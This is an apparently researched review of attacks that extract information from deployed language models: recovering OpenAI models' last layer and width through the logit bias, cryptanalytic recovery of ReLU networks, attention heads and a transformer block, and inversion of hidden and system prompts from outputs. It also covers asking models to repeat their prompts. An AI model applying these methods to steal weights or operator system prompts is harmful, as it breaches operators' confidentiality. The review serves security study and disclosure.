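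The plane can also identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues took a list of scores from one training snapshot of the small model Pythia-70m and found that it fitted only that snapshot's plane, not those of the snapshots just before and after. A customer could use this to notice unannounced updates. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the plane does not, the operator has probably changed a hidden prompt or an earlier layer. Finlayson and colleagues therefore regard the leak as a useful feature, and argue that knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model.

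### Rebuilding the full list of scores

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the whole list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to other tokens' scores. Both groups used the bias to raise unlikely tokens into the top five, a few at a time, until they had covered the vocabulary. Raising one token lowers the probabilities of all the rest, so they kept the most likely token in the top five each time and measured the others relative to it. Recovering 100,000 scores this way takes about 25,000 queries.

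Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They could tell the copies apart by the gap between the log-probabilities of two tokens they had not biased, but they estimated that this took about five times as many queries.

Carlini and colleagues then asked what would happen if the API returned less information. They measured precision by how many binary digits of the rebuilt scores matched the true ones.

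| What the API shows | Precision (bits) | Queries per score |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities, free choice of bias | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| One log-probability, bias of 0 or −1 only | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No log-probabilities, simplest method | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No log-probabilities, best method | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Without log-probabilities, the attacker sees only which token the model picks. The attacker can still use the logit bias to find the gap between two tokens' scores, but each answer gives far less information. The best method needs about 15 times as many queries as the attack on five log-probabilities and is less precise.

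Counting bits shows that the attacker can't improve much on this. OpenAI allowed users to bias at most 300 tokens at a time, and an answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits. Locating a score within a range of 100 to a precision of 18 bits takes about 24.6 bits, which requires at least about 3.0 queries. The best method used 3.7. This assumes that a score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Real scores tend to cluster, so a method that exploited this might need fewer queries.

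### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, got the company's permission before attacking five of its models. They ran the full extraction only on ada and babbage, and estimated its cost for the others.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
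| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average, after the researchers allowed for the unknown transformation. Finding the width takes fewer queries than recovering the matrix because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the model is wide, rather than for the whole vocabulary.

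Carlini and colleagues also used the answers to work out which of two common methods ada and babbage use to scale the hidden state before the last matrix. One method, layer normalisation, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension. The answers from both models were missing a dimension, so both use layer normalisation.

At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a slightly later version. They collected nearly 6,000 answers in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit, because faulty answers can only add apparent dimensions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two. That is weak evidence for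 an OpenAI model, since the company's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. Their estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo had around 7 billion active parameters depends on the same guess.

### The disclosure and the changes to the APIs

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Anthropic was not vulnerable because it had never offered a logit bias.

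OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the change, but developers noticed it. One wrote in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still influenced which tokens the model produced but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. This meant users could no longer use the bias to choose which tokens' log-probabilities to see. However, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, they could by then see twenty log-probabilities instead of five.

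The *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* post acknowledges that the change made the attack more expensive but not impossible, since an attacker can still use the bias without log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the plane of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,400 without log-probabilities and $410 with them. They also point out that only one person has to pay. Once someone publishes the plane, each further answer would cost others about a twenty-fourth as much.

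Removing the logit bias would stop every attack in either paper, but developers use it to block words and control formats. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. An operator could also hide the model's true width by adding columns of small weights to the last matrix and feeding them random numbers. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the scores and limiting the rate of queries, which a later section covers.

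Log-probabilities can reveal information about a model even when the user can't influence them. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to work out which number format a model uses for its scores. They searched for a constant that, when added to all twenty log-probabilities, made each a value that the format can represent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. Unlike the matrix, the number format is a single fact about the model, and further calls would only confirm it.

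The models in the 2024 experiments are now mostly gone. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo for 23 October.

### Why the method stops at one layer

The 262 million weights in LLaMA 65B's last layer are only about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Collecting more answers of the same kind does not extend the attack to the rest, because the layers below contain nonlinear steps. Such a step might replace negative numbers with zero, so that 1 stays 1 and −1 becomes 0. Those two outputs add up to 1, but applying the step to the sum of the inputs gives 0. Combining inputs no longer combines the outputs in the same way, so the counting argument fails. The *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* post says that a single nonlinearity is enough to protect the next layer from this attack. Researchers have recovered deeper layers only with other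 methods, which the next section covers.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted exact information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

### The cost of resolving the ambiguity

The attacker can remove part of the unknown transformation by using the fact that a model's outputs lie on an ellipse. The counting method does not use this fact. Suppose the toy model scales its hidden states to length 1, so that they lie on a circle. In the attacker's coordinates, the true state (a, b) becomes (a − b, b). The state (1, 0) stays the same, (0, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.2, 0.8). Their lengths are now 1, 1.41 and 0.82, because the circle has become a tilted ellipse.

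An attacker who can work out the shape of the ellipse can transform it back into a circle, and the same transformation brings the recovered weights closer to the true ones. Only a rotation or reflection remains unknown, because either one maps a circle onto itself. This leaves roughly half as many numbers undetermined. Carlini and colleagues described the method and ran it on Pythia-14M, but judged it too slow for large production models.

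In 2025 Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of the answers needed to determine the ellipse, using OpenAI's prices from September of that year.

| Model | Width | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.18 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Hypothetical 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

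Recovering the last matrix of the 70-billion-weight model up to a linear transformation would take about 8,192 answers, and the ellipse requires about 4,100 times as many. Each answer must also include scores for at least as many tokens as the model is wide, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. If gpt-3.5-turbo's width was 4,096, its ellipse would cost about $103,000. For the largest model, the $16.5 million would determine about 34 million numbers, or 0.05% of the weights.

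The attacker then has to fit an ellipse to the answers, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting for widths from 8 to 256 on 64 processors and extended the curve. They estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-weight model, though they warn that extrapolating so far gives only a rough idea. A larger cluster would shorten the time, but the best method they know also needs memory that grows with the fourth power of the width, on the order of a quadrillion numbers for a width of 8,192. Large problems did not fit into the memory of graphics processors, and approximations made the results very inaccurate.

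Of these two obstacles, only the number of answers is a mathematical requirement, because a smaller set is consistent with many different ellipses. The fitting time reflects only the methods found so far. In principle, a perfect general-purpose equation solver could make it grow with the fourth power of the width instead of the sixth. At a width of 8,192, that would be about 67 million times faster, enough to cut several thousand years to less than an hour if nothing else changed. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether such a solver was possible.

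They therefore call the difficulty "only polynomial", which is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. Doubling a model's width multiplies the fitting time by 64, while doubling the length of a 128-bit cipher key multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸. They mainly want to use the ellipse to prove where an output came from. An operator could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether the operator's model had produced a harmful answer. The flat plane would not work for this, because anyone who had recovered it through the API could invent scores that lie on it.

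## Whole small networks, and one transformer block, recovered by queries

The nonlinear steps that keep the counting attack from getting past a model's last layer also give an attacker a way into the layers below. Most research on this uses simpler networks than language models, built from fully connected layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, then adds the results together with a constant called the bias. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero if it isn't. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

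### Weights from a change of slope

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the network multiplies its output by 3. The neuron switches at the input (1, 1), where the sum is zero. An attacker who has found this point queries the network there and at a step of 0.1 on either side, then subtracts twice the middle output from the sum of the outer two. Neurons that don't switch nearby contribute nothing to the result, because their outputs change linearly. The result is 0.6 for steps in x₁ and 0.3 for steps in x₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Steps that raise both inputs together give 0.3. They would give 0.9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite. The weights must therefore be 2 and −1 multiplied by some positive or negative constant.

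Cryptanalysts call this result the neuron's signature. The unknown multiple doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the next layer's weights on it leaves every output unchanged. The overall sign does matter, because a neuron that computes −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 switches at the same place and with the same change of slope as one that computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, but is active on the opposite side.

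To find a switching point, the attacker measures the slope of the network's output at both ends of a line segment in input space. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches in between. If only one does, it must switch where the two straight pieces would meet. The attacker checks the output at that point and, if it doesn't match the prediction, cuts the segment in half and searches each half.

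After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its output for any input and treat the second layer as if it were the first. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker no longer controls their inputs directly. The attacker can't measure the weights attached to any neuron that is off at a switching point, so each point yields only part of a signature. One point might give the first, second and fourth weights of a neuron, and another the first, second and fifth. If the ratio of the first weight to the second is the same at both points, the attacker assumes that both belong to the same neuron and merges the partial signatures.

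As with the key bytes in a power analysis attack, the attacker can work on one neuron without knowing the others in its layer, because a small enough change to the input does not change the state of any other neuron.

### From three layers to eight

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced the method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which limited the method to small networks of at most about three layers.

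*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed the exponential step, which was finding the neurons' signs. Its main technique nudges the input in the direction that changes the target neuron most. On the active side of the neuron's switching point, the change reaches the output, and on the inactive side the ReLU blocks it. The nudge also disturbs other neurons, so the attacker repeats the test at many switching points and takes a vote. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the attack found the signs of all but ten neurons. The paper assumed that the attacker already had every signature.

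That assumption was the weak point. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues showed in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) that signature recovery broke down after the third layer. After 36 hours attacking a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they had recovered only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues explained the failure and largely fixed it in *Navigating the Deep* (2025). One cause is that the attacker has too few equations. If only two neurons in the first layer are active at some input, the values in later layers can vary in at most two directions there, which is too few to solve for three weights. In one test network, only about 6% of the fourth layer's switching points gave a unique answer. By combining the possible answers from pairs of points, Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of the points.

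Neurons in deeper layers also produced consistent signatures, which the attack wrongly assigned to the layer being recovered. Earlier researchers had thought this very unlikely. To detect these false signatures, Liu and colleagues follow the surface on which the neuron switches. If the neuron is in the layer being recovered, this surface bends only where a neuron in an earlier layer switches, and the attacker already knows those neurons. A bend anywhere else shows that the neuron lies deeper.

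They then ran the whole attack from queries alone, on networks trained to recognise digits or small photographs.

| Hidden layers | Task | Weights | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 neurons | Digits | 6,800 | 300 million | All layers, in under two hours |
| 8 of 8 neurons | Photographs | 25,000 | 930 million | All layers, in about 20 hours |
| 8 of 16 neurons | Digits | 14,500 | 590 million | Stopped at the seventh layer |

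For both of the networks they finished, Liu and colleagues report recovering more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output. The first layer inflates that figure because it holds more than 90% of all the weights and is the easiest to recover. In some later layers they recovered only 85% to 93%. They therefore also measured the share of inputs for which no missing weight matters, and found it was about 74%. On those inputs the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 0.04%. Numerical error, which grows from layer to layer, mainly limits the attack.

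All of these attacks assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input, sees the output to 64-bit precision and knows the number and size of the layers. The last assumption may not be necessary. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guessed a layer's width and raised the guess one neuron at a time. If the guess is two neurons too wide, the signatures recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the approach from ReLUs to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, and could often work out which one a network used.

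### Recovery from labels alone

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "cat". A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, by the formula in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026). Labels also leave more of the model undetermined than scores do, because doubling all the scores or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which is highest.

An attacker can still detect slope changes from labels by following the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes. The attacker finds a point on it by repeatedly halving the segment between two inputs with different labels. The boundary bends where a neuron switches and is flat elsewhere. If the network has three input coordinates, the flat pieces are parts of planes that meet in a line, and the plane on which the neuron switches contains that line. Two such lines from the same neuron determine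 its plane, and the plane's tilt gives the neuron's signature.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used these bends in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025). They claimed that the attack's running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of neurons and layers. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend until a neuron in a later layer switches, which usually happens sooner on the active side. Because this is not always true, the attacker takes a vote over many bends, and a reliable result needs about 100 per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later ones. In experiments on trained networks, the researchers read the boundary's direction from the network's internals instead of measuring it through queries.

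### Neurons that never switch

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim about how much work the attack takes. The attack can find a neuron only if some of the attacker's inputs turn it on and others turn it off. They trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing, and in each layer they looked for the neuron least likely to change state. The probability that this neuron changed state fell exponentially with depth. The share of a neuron's bends that the attack found was proportional to the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. If a neuron is off for one input in a million, that chance is about two in a million.

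An attack can safely miss a neuron that is always off, because that neuron contributes nothing. A neuron that is always on feeds into every later layer, so missing it corrupts the next layer's signatures and can make the attack fail. Finding a neuron that very rarely switches off may take exponentially many queries, and no number of queries will directly reveal one that never does.

Ito and colleagues also propose a way round the problem, called cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on only computes a weighted sum, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the attacker can estimate their combined effect from that layer's switching points. The resulting copy gives the right answer as long as the neuron stays on.

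The 2025 claim and this objection conflict less than the paper titles suggest. The attack scales polynomially if the attacker can find bends for every neuron efficiently, an assumption behind the 2025 claim. The exponential trend was measured on one family of trained networks and has not been proved for all deep networks. It also matters much less to an attacker who will accept a copy that fails only on inputs too rare to find.

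The 2025 group has since added an attack to its paper that uses only queries, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The group didn't train this network but constructed its weights to make the signs unusually easy to find. In September 2026 the three critics went further with trained networks, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). Their method finds signs without any extra queries. At each bend the attacker already knows the direction of the boundary on both sides. On the active side, the neuron's own weights are part of that direction, so the direction's similarity to the neuron's signature varies more from bend to bend. Their analysis predicts that about 45 bends are enough to tell the sides apart. Given 50 bends per neuron on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method got 506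 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers. Walking along the boundary got 337 right, not far above the 255 expected from guessing. This comparison assumed that the attacker already had perfect signatures and earlier layers.

Ito and colleagues then ran the full attack on four trained networks with layers of 16 neurons. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of inputs. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not digits or clothing.

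The networks with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries each, and those with six took about 106 billion, though the two extra layers added only 4% to the number of weights. The researchers collected 20 times as many bends for the deeper networks, at about 265,000 queries per bend. In principle, about 136,000 labels could carry the roughly 450,000 bits in 14,000 32-bit weights, but nobody has found a way to extract the weights with anything close to that few queries.

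None of the four networks had a neuron that was always on, so the experiments didn't test the case that started the dispute.

### Attention heads

Language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward network, much like the ones above, and an attention step that lets each token's vector draw on the tokens before it. An attention head scores each token against the final token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

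*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention head exactly with simple queries. Suppose every token is a single number, its value is 2 times the token, and its score is 0.5 times the token times the last token. The attacker wants to find the secret numbers 2 and 0.5.

- With only one token in the sequence, that token gets the whole share. Sending 1 returns 2, which is the first secret.
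- Sending 2 followed by 1 gives scores of 1 and 0.5, shares of 62.2% and 37.8%, and an output of 3.245. The attacker knows that the two values are 4 and 2, and so can work out the shares. The natural logarithm of 0.622/0.378 is 0.5, which is the gap between the scores. The tokens differ by 1 and the last token is 1, so the second secret is 0.5.

For vectors of width d, this takes d queries for the value weights and d² for the scoring matrix, or about 66,000 queries in total for a width of 256. Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that the method tolerates small errors in the outputs under certain conditions.

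Real blocks have several heads, and the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same scoring matrix, no query can separate them, and the attacker can recover only the total of their value weights. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover all the others. They send one altered token followed by m copies of an ordinary one. As m grows, the altered token's share of the attention shrinks along a different curve in each head, and 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. Further queries match up the heads found in different measurements. For H heads and width d, the attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries in total, or about 2.1 million for eight heads and a width of 256.

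The proof assumes exact outputs. Kim and Kim's two-head example shows that, without further conditions on the heads, there is no general limit on how much a small output error can grow.

### One complete transformer block

A block also rescales the vectors before each step and adds each step's input back to its output. The attacker sees the result only after both steps, and the feed-forward network's input depends on attention weights the attacker doesn't yet know. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) presents an attack that recovers the whole block.

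The attack begins with sequences that end in a vector of zeros. Every attention score is then zero, so each head averages the tokens evenly, and only the sum of the heads' value matrices affects the output. Once the attacker has that sum, they can recover the feed-forward network and then separate the individual heads. Finally, they adjust all the estimates together until they fit the observed outputs.

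The largest blocks had a width of 256, eight heads and up to 1,049,088 weights. Zheng and colleagues needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight. This is possible because each answer contains 256 numbers. The copy's error on new inputs depended almost entirely on the target block's number format. It was at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 64-bit numbers, 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers, and 0.1% or 0.8% with the two common 16-bit formats.

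The copy matches the block's behaviour but not all of its stored matrices. For instance, a head's score depends only on the product of two matrices, and many pairs give the same product. The experiments used synthetic blocks, not blocks from a trained language model.

Researchers have recovered more than one block only under conditions more favorable to the attacker. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that recovers small synthetic transformers with several layers. The attack requires the final vectors for every token, and its experiments used 128-bit arithmetic.

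### What separates a block from a deployed model

| | The single-block attack | A deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any real-valued vectors up to a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Output | The last token's full vector | Text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities |
| Context | The attacker sets the whole sequence | The operator may put a hidden prompt in front |
| Word order | The block has no position information | The model encodes each token's position |
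| Design | The attacker knows it | Often secret |
| Size | One block, about a million weights | Dozens of blocks, billions of weights |

The difference in inputs may be the most fundamental. Measuring a change of slope requires very small steps around a chosen point, which a user who can send only tokens can't take. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker can choose from only 100,000 fixed vectors at each position, and those vectors are secret weights.

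A deployed model's outputs also contain much less information, since a user often sees only text. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the attack on OpenAI's last layer recovered far less than their own attack, but in a harder and more realistic setting.

Depth would be a problem even with perfect access. An attacker who recovers one block at a time carries the error from each block into the next, and 16-bit arithmetic leaves an error of 0.1% or more after the first block. Liu and colleagues' attack on ReLU networks, which used 64-bit outputs, stopped at the seventh layer when the layers were only 16 neurons wide. LLaMA 65B has about 62,000 times as many weights as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered.

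The number of queries is also a practical barrier when the interface returns only labels. Ito and colleagues used 106 billion queries on a network of 14,000 weights, which would take more than three years at 1,000 queries per second. An attacker who wants a model's abilities but not its weights can instead train a copy on its answers, which a later section covers.

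## Hidden prompts reconstructed from a model's outputs

A hidden prompt contains much less information than a model's weights. In the first experiments on recovering prompts from outputs, each prompt had at most 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it held at most about 960 bits.

Prompt inversion is the reconstruction of a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The attacker collects many known prompts, runs them through a model, and trains a second model, the inverter, to turn each output back into its prompt. The attacker then feeds the inverter the outputs of an unknown prompt. The outputs don't have to contain every word of the prompt, because the inverter also learns what prompts usually look like.

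### One step's probabilities

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from all the text so far, so those probabilities can carry traces of earlier words that no longer matter to the next token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Further along in the text, the swap barely changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but the full lists of probabilities still differed in many bits. Much of the trace was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

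Their inverter takes the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at a single step. For Llama 2 7B that is 32,000 numbers, which the researchers cut into 42 pieces. A small network converts each piece into a vector that the inverter processes like a word. The researchers built the inverter from T5-base, an existing text model with 222 million weights, and trained it on about 2.3 million prompts. It recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts word for word from Llama 2, and 23.4% from Llama 2 Chat, the version tuned for conversation.

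Many of the failed reconstructions had the right form but the wrong details. One prompt gave the publication year of John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and asked whether he won the Nobel Prize that year. The reconstruction asked whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951. The probabilities favoured neither title, so the inverter had guessed. The fluency of a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that its names and numbers are right. The inverter also did worse on prompts unlike its training data. From Llama 2 Chat, it exactly recovered 8.2% of programming requests and 6.6% of prompts from a set of conversations that included much toxic content.

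A model's list of next-token probabilities can hold enough information to encode the prompt. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096, and 4,096 independent numbers at 16 bits each could hold about 65,000 bits. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Nikolaou and colleagues suggesting that different prompts always lead to different hidden states. If so, the obstacles are working out which prompt fits and seeing the numbers precisely enough.

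If an API returns only the chosen token, an attacker needs hundreds of thousands of queries with a logit bias to rebuild the list of next-token probabilities for one prompt. Showing only the most likely tokens protects well against this inverter. Morris and colleagues found that its reconstructions stayed poor until it had almost the whole list.

### Many answers as text

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used ordinary text instead of the probabilities. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt, at a high temperature to make them differ. Their inverter, also based on T5, encodes each answer separately and then uses all of them to write the prompt, so its memory use grows with the number of answers, not with the square of that number. The inverter needed only 30,000 training prompts and recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat and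 41.0% from Llama 2.

Having many answers per prompt clearly helped, since a text inverter that Morris and colleagues had tried with one answer per prompt recovered no prompts exactly. But going from 64 answers to 256 raised the BLEU score, which measures the overlap in short runs of words between two texts on a scale of 100, only from 56.8 to 57.7. The later answers mostly repeat what the earlier ones revealed. The inverter's training may also have limited the gains, since it used only 64 answers per prompt.

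### Many steps of one answer

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by using the probabilities at many successive steps of one answer. Because a model's outputs lie on a plane, as the attack on OpenAI's last layer showed, the method can keep about 4,200 numbers per step for Llama 2 7B instead of 32,000 without losing information. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that collecting 21 steps this way would cost less than collecting one full list of probabilities.

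The inverter reads one vector per step. On Llama 2 Chat, its results improved steadily as the number of steps grew.

| Input to the inverter | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| One step, 2023 method | 23.4% |
| 64 text answers, 2024 method | 21.1% |
| One step, 2025 method | 24.3% |
| 16 steps | 40.5% |
| 32 steps | 47.0% |
| 64 steps (inverter trained on 32) | 51.1% |

The extra steps help because chat models tend to paraphrase the prompt as they answer, and they may not reach its later parts until well into the answer. In one example, the inverter could not recover the word "afraid" until the model wrote "fear". Some words became recoverable without such an obviously related word in the output. The gains continued past the number of steps used in training, then levelled off.

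Recovery varied widely between prompts and between models. On Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues recovered 60.5% of programming prompts exactly, while the text-only method recovered 16.9%. Their method recovered only 13.0% of the conversational set. An inverter trained on 16 steps and given 32 recovered 45.4% of prompts from Llama 2 Chat and 32.6% from Llama 3 Instruct. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes inversion harder, but they did not test this.

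These figures leave out the work of preparing the inverter. Nazir and colleagues could run two million training prompts through an open model and pay only for the computing. To do the same with 16 steps per prompt on a closed model of gpt-3.5-turbo's estimated width, an attacker would need about 147 billion scores. That is about 37 billion queries at four scores per query, the rate in the attack on OpenAI's last layer.

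An inverter trained on one model can be used to attack another, which avoids training a new one for each target but works less well. When the researchers applied their Llama 2 inverter to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 37.7 out of 100 on token F1, which measures how many tokens two texts share regardless of order, while the text-only method scored 61.0. The inverter seems to learn to rely on details in the probabilities that are specific to each model.

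### Newer methods that need only text

The strongest models from OpenAI and Google now mostly return no log-probabilities, so recent work that uses only output text is more relevant to them. Two newer methods recover prompts from a single answer, but each also needs something else from the target model.

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (November 2025) trained a small encoder to convert a model's answer into vectors, which the same model, with its weights unchanged, turns into a reconstructed prompt. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the weights. This is realistic when a company runs an openly published model behind a hidden prompt, or when a system splits one model's layers among several computers and the last computer sees the answer but not the prompt. On Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly,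 averaged over eight datasets, compared with 4.0% for the 2024 text-only method under the same conditions.

Suhail and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that does not need the target model's weights or probabilities. They trained a second model, the inverter, from scratch to predict the previous token instead of the next one. For training data, they generated 256 tokens with the target model from each token in its vocabulary and reversed the text. They then fine-tuned the inverter on 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them. Given a new answer in reverse, the inverter continues backwards into the prompt. One pass through a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens requires about 38 million tokens of generated text, and each further pass uses newly generated text.

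Their main result is an "exact match" score of 64.8% on the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. This can't be the share of prompts recovered in full. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would then have been at least 64.8, and it was 63.6. The score is not comparable with the 51.1% that Nazir and colleagues reported. The average F1 was 12 on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which uses a different tokenizer from the inverter.

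| Method | Needed for each prompt | Needed to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, one step | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | The same for 2.3 million prompts |
| 2024, text | 64 answers | Answers to 30,000 prompts |
| 2025, many steps | About as many log-probabilities per step as the model is wide | The same for 2 million prompts |
| November 2025, text | One answer, or several | The target's weights and answers to 15,000 prompts per dataset |
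| July 2026, text | One answer | The target's tokenizer and 38 million generated tokens per pass |

### System prompts

The prompts in most of these tests were single requests from a user. System prompts are usually longer, and much of their text influences the answers only indirectly. To study them, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov had GPT-3.5 write 26,000 system prompts, based on the names and descriptions of real apps built on ChatGPT. They then asked ordinary questions about each app and collected 64 short outputs per system prompt.

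The inverter reached a BLEU score of 36.8 on unseen prompts of this synthetic kind, but only 5.6 on 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, even after fine-tuning on 50 others. It also tended to write about 200 tokens regardless of the original's length, so its reconstructions of prompts averaging 433 tokens were less than half as long as the originals.

The reconstructions often kept most of the original prompt's meaning. In 62% of the real cases, GPT-4o judged that the two prompts would likely produce similar outputs. That may be enough to clone an app, but not to recover a password or an exact rule.

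Using output probabilities improved the results but did not change this pattern. On two collections of system prompts for Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues' inverter had BLEU scores of 7.7 and 10.8, against 2.7 and 6.3 for the text-only method. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the score for the GPT Store prompts rose to 16.4. They did not report how many system prompts they recovered exactly. Ye and colleagues recovered two of 500 exactly (0.4%), although GPT-4o rated 94.2% of their reconstructions as close in meaning.

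Some parts of a system prompt may never affect the answers an attacker sees. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that tells a model to act as a historian until the user enters a certain word, then to act as a technology forecaster. An attacker who doesn't know the word sees only the historian's answers. These reveal almost nothing about the second instruction, so collecting more of them won't recover it. Different prompts can also produce identical text. In an example from Ye and colleagues, "3−1" and "1+1" both produce "2".

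### Systems that repeat their prompts

Models will often repeat their prompts when a user asks for them, so the attacker doesn't need an inverter. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), using 11 models and prompts from three sources. They counted a recovery as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that standard they recovered 68% of prompts from the most resistant model, Alpaca-7B, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama 2 Chat model.

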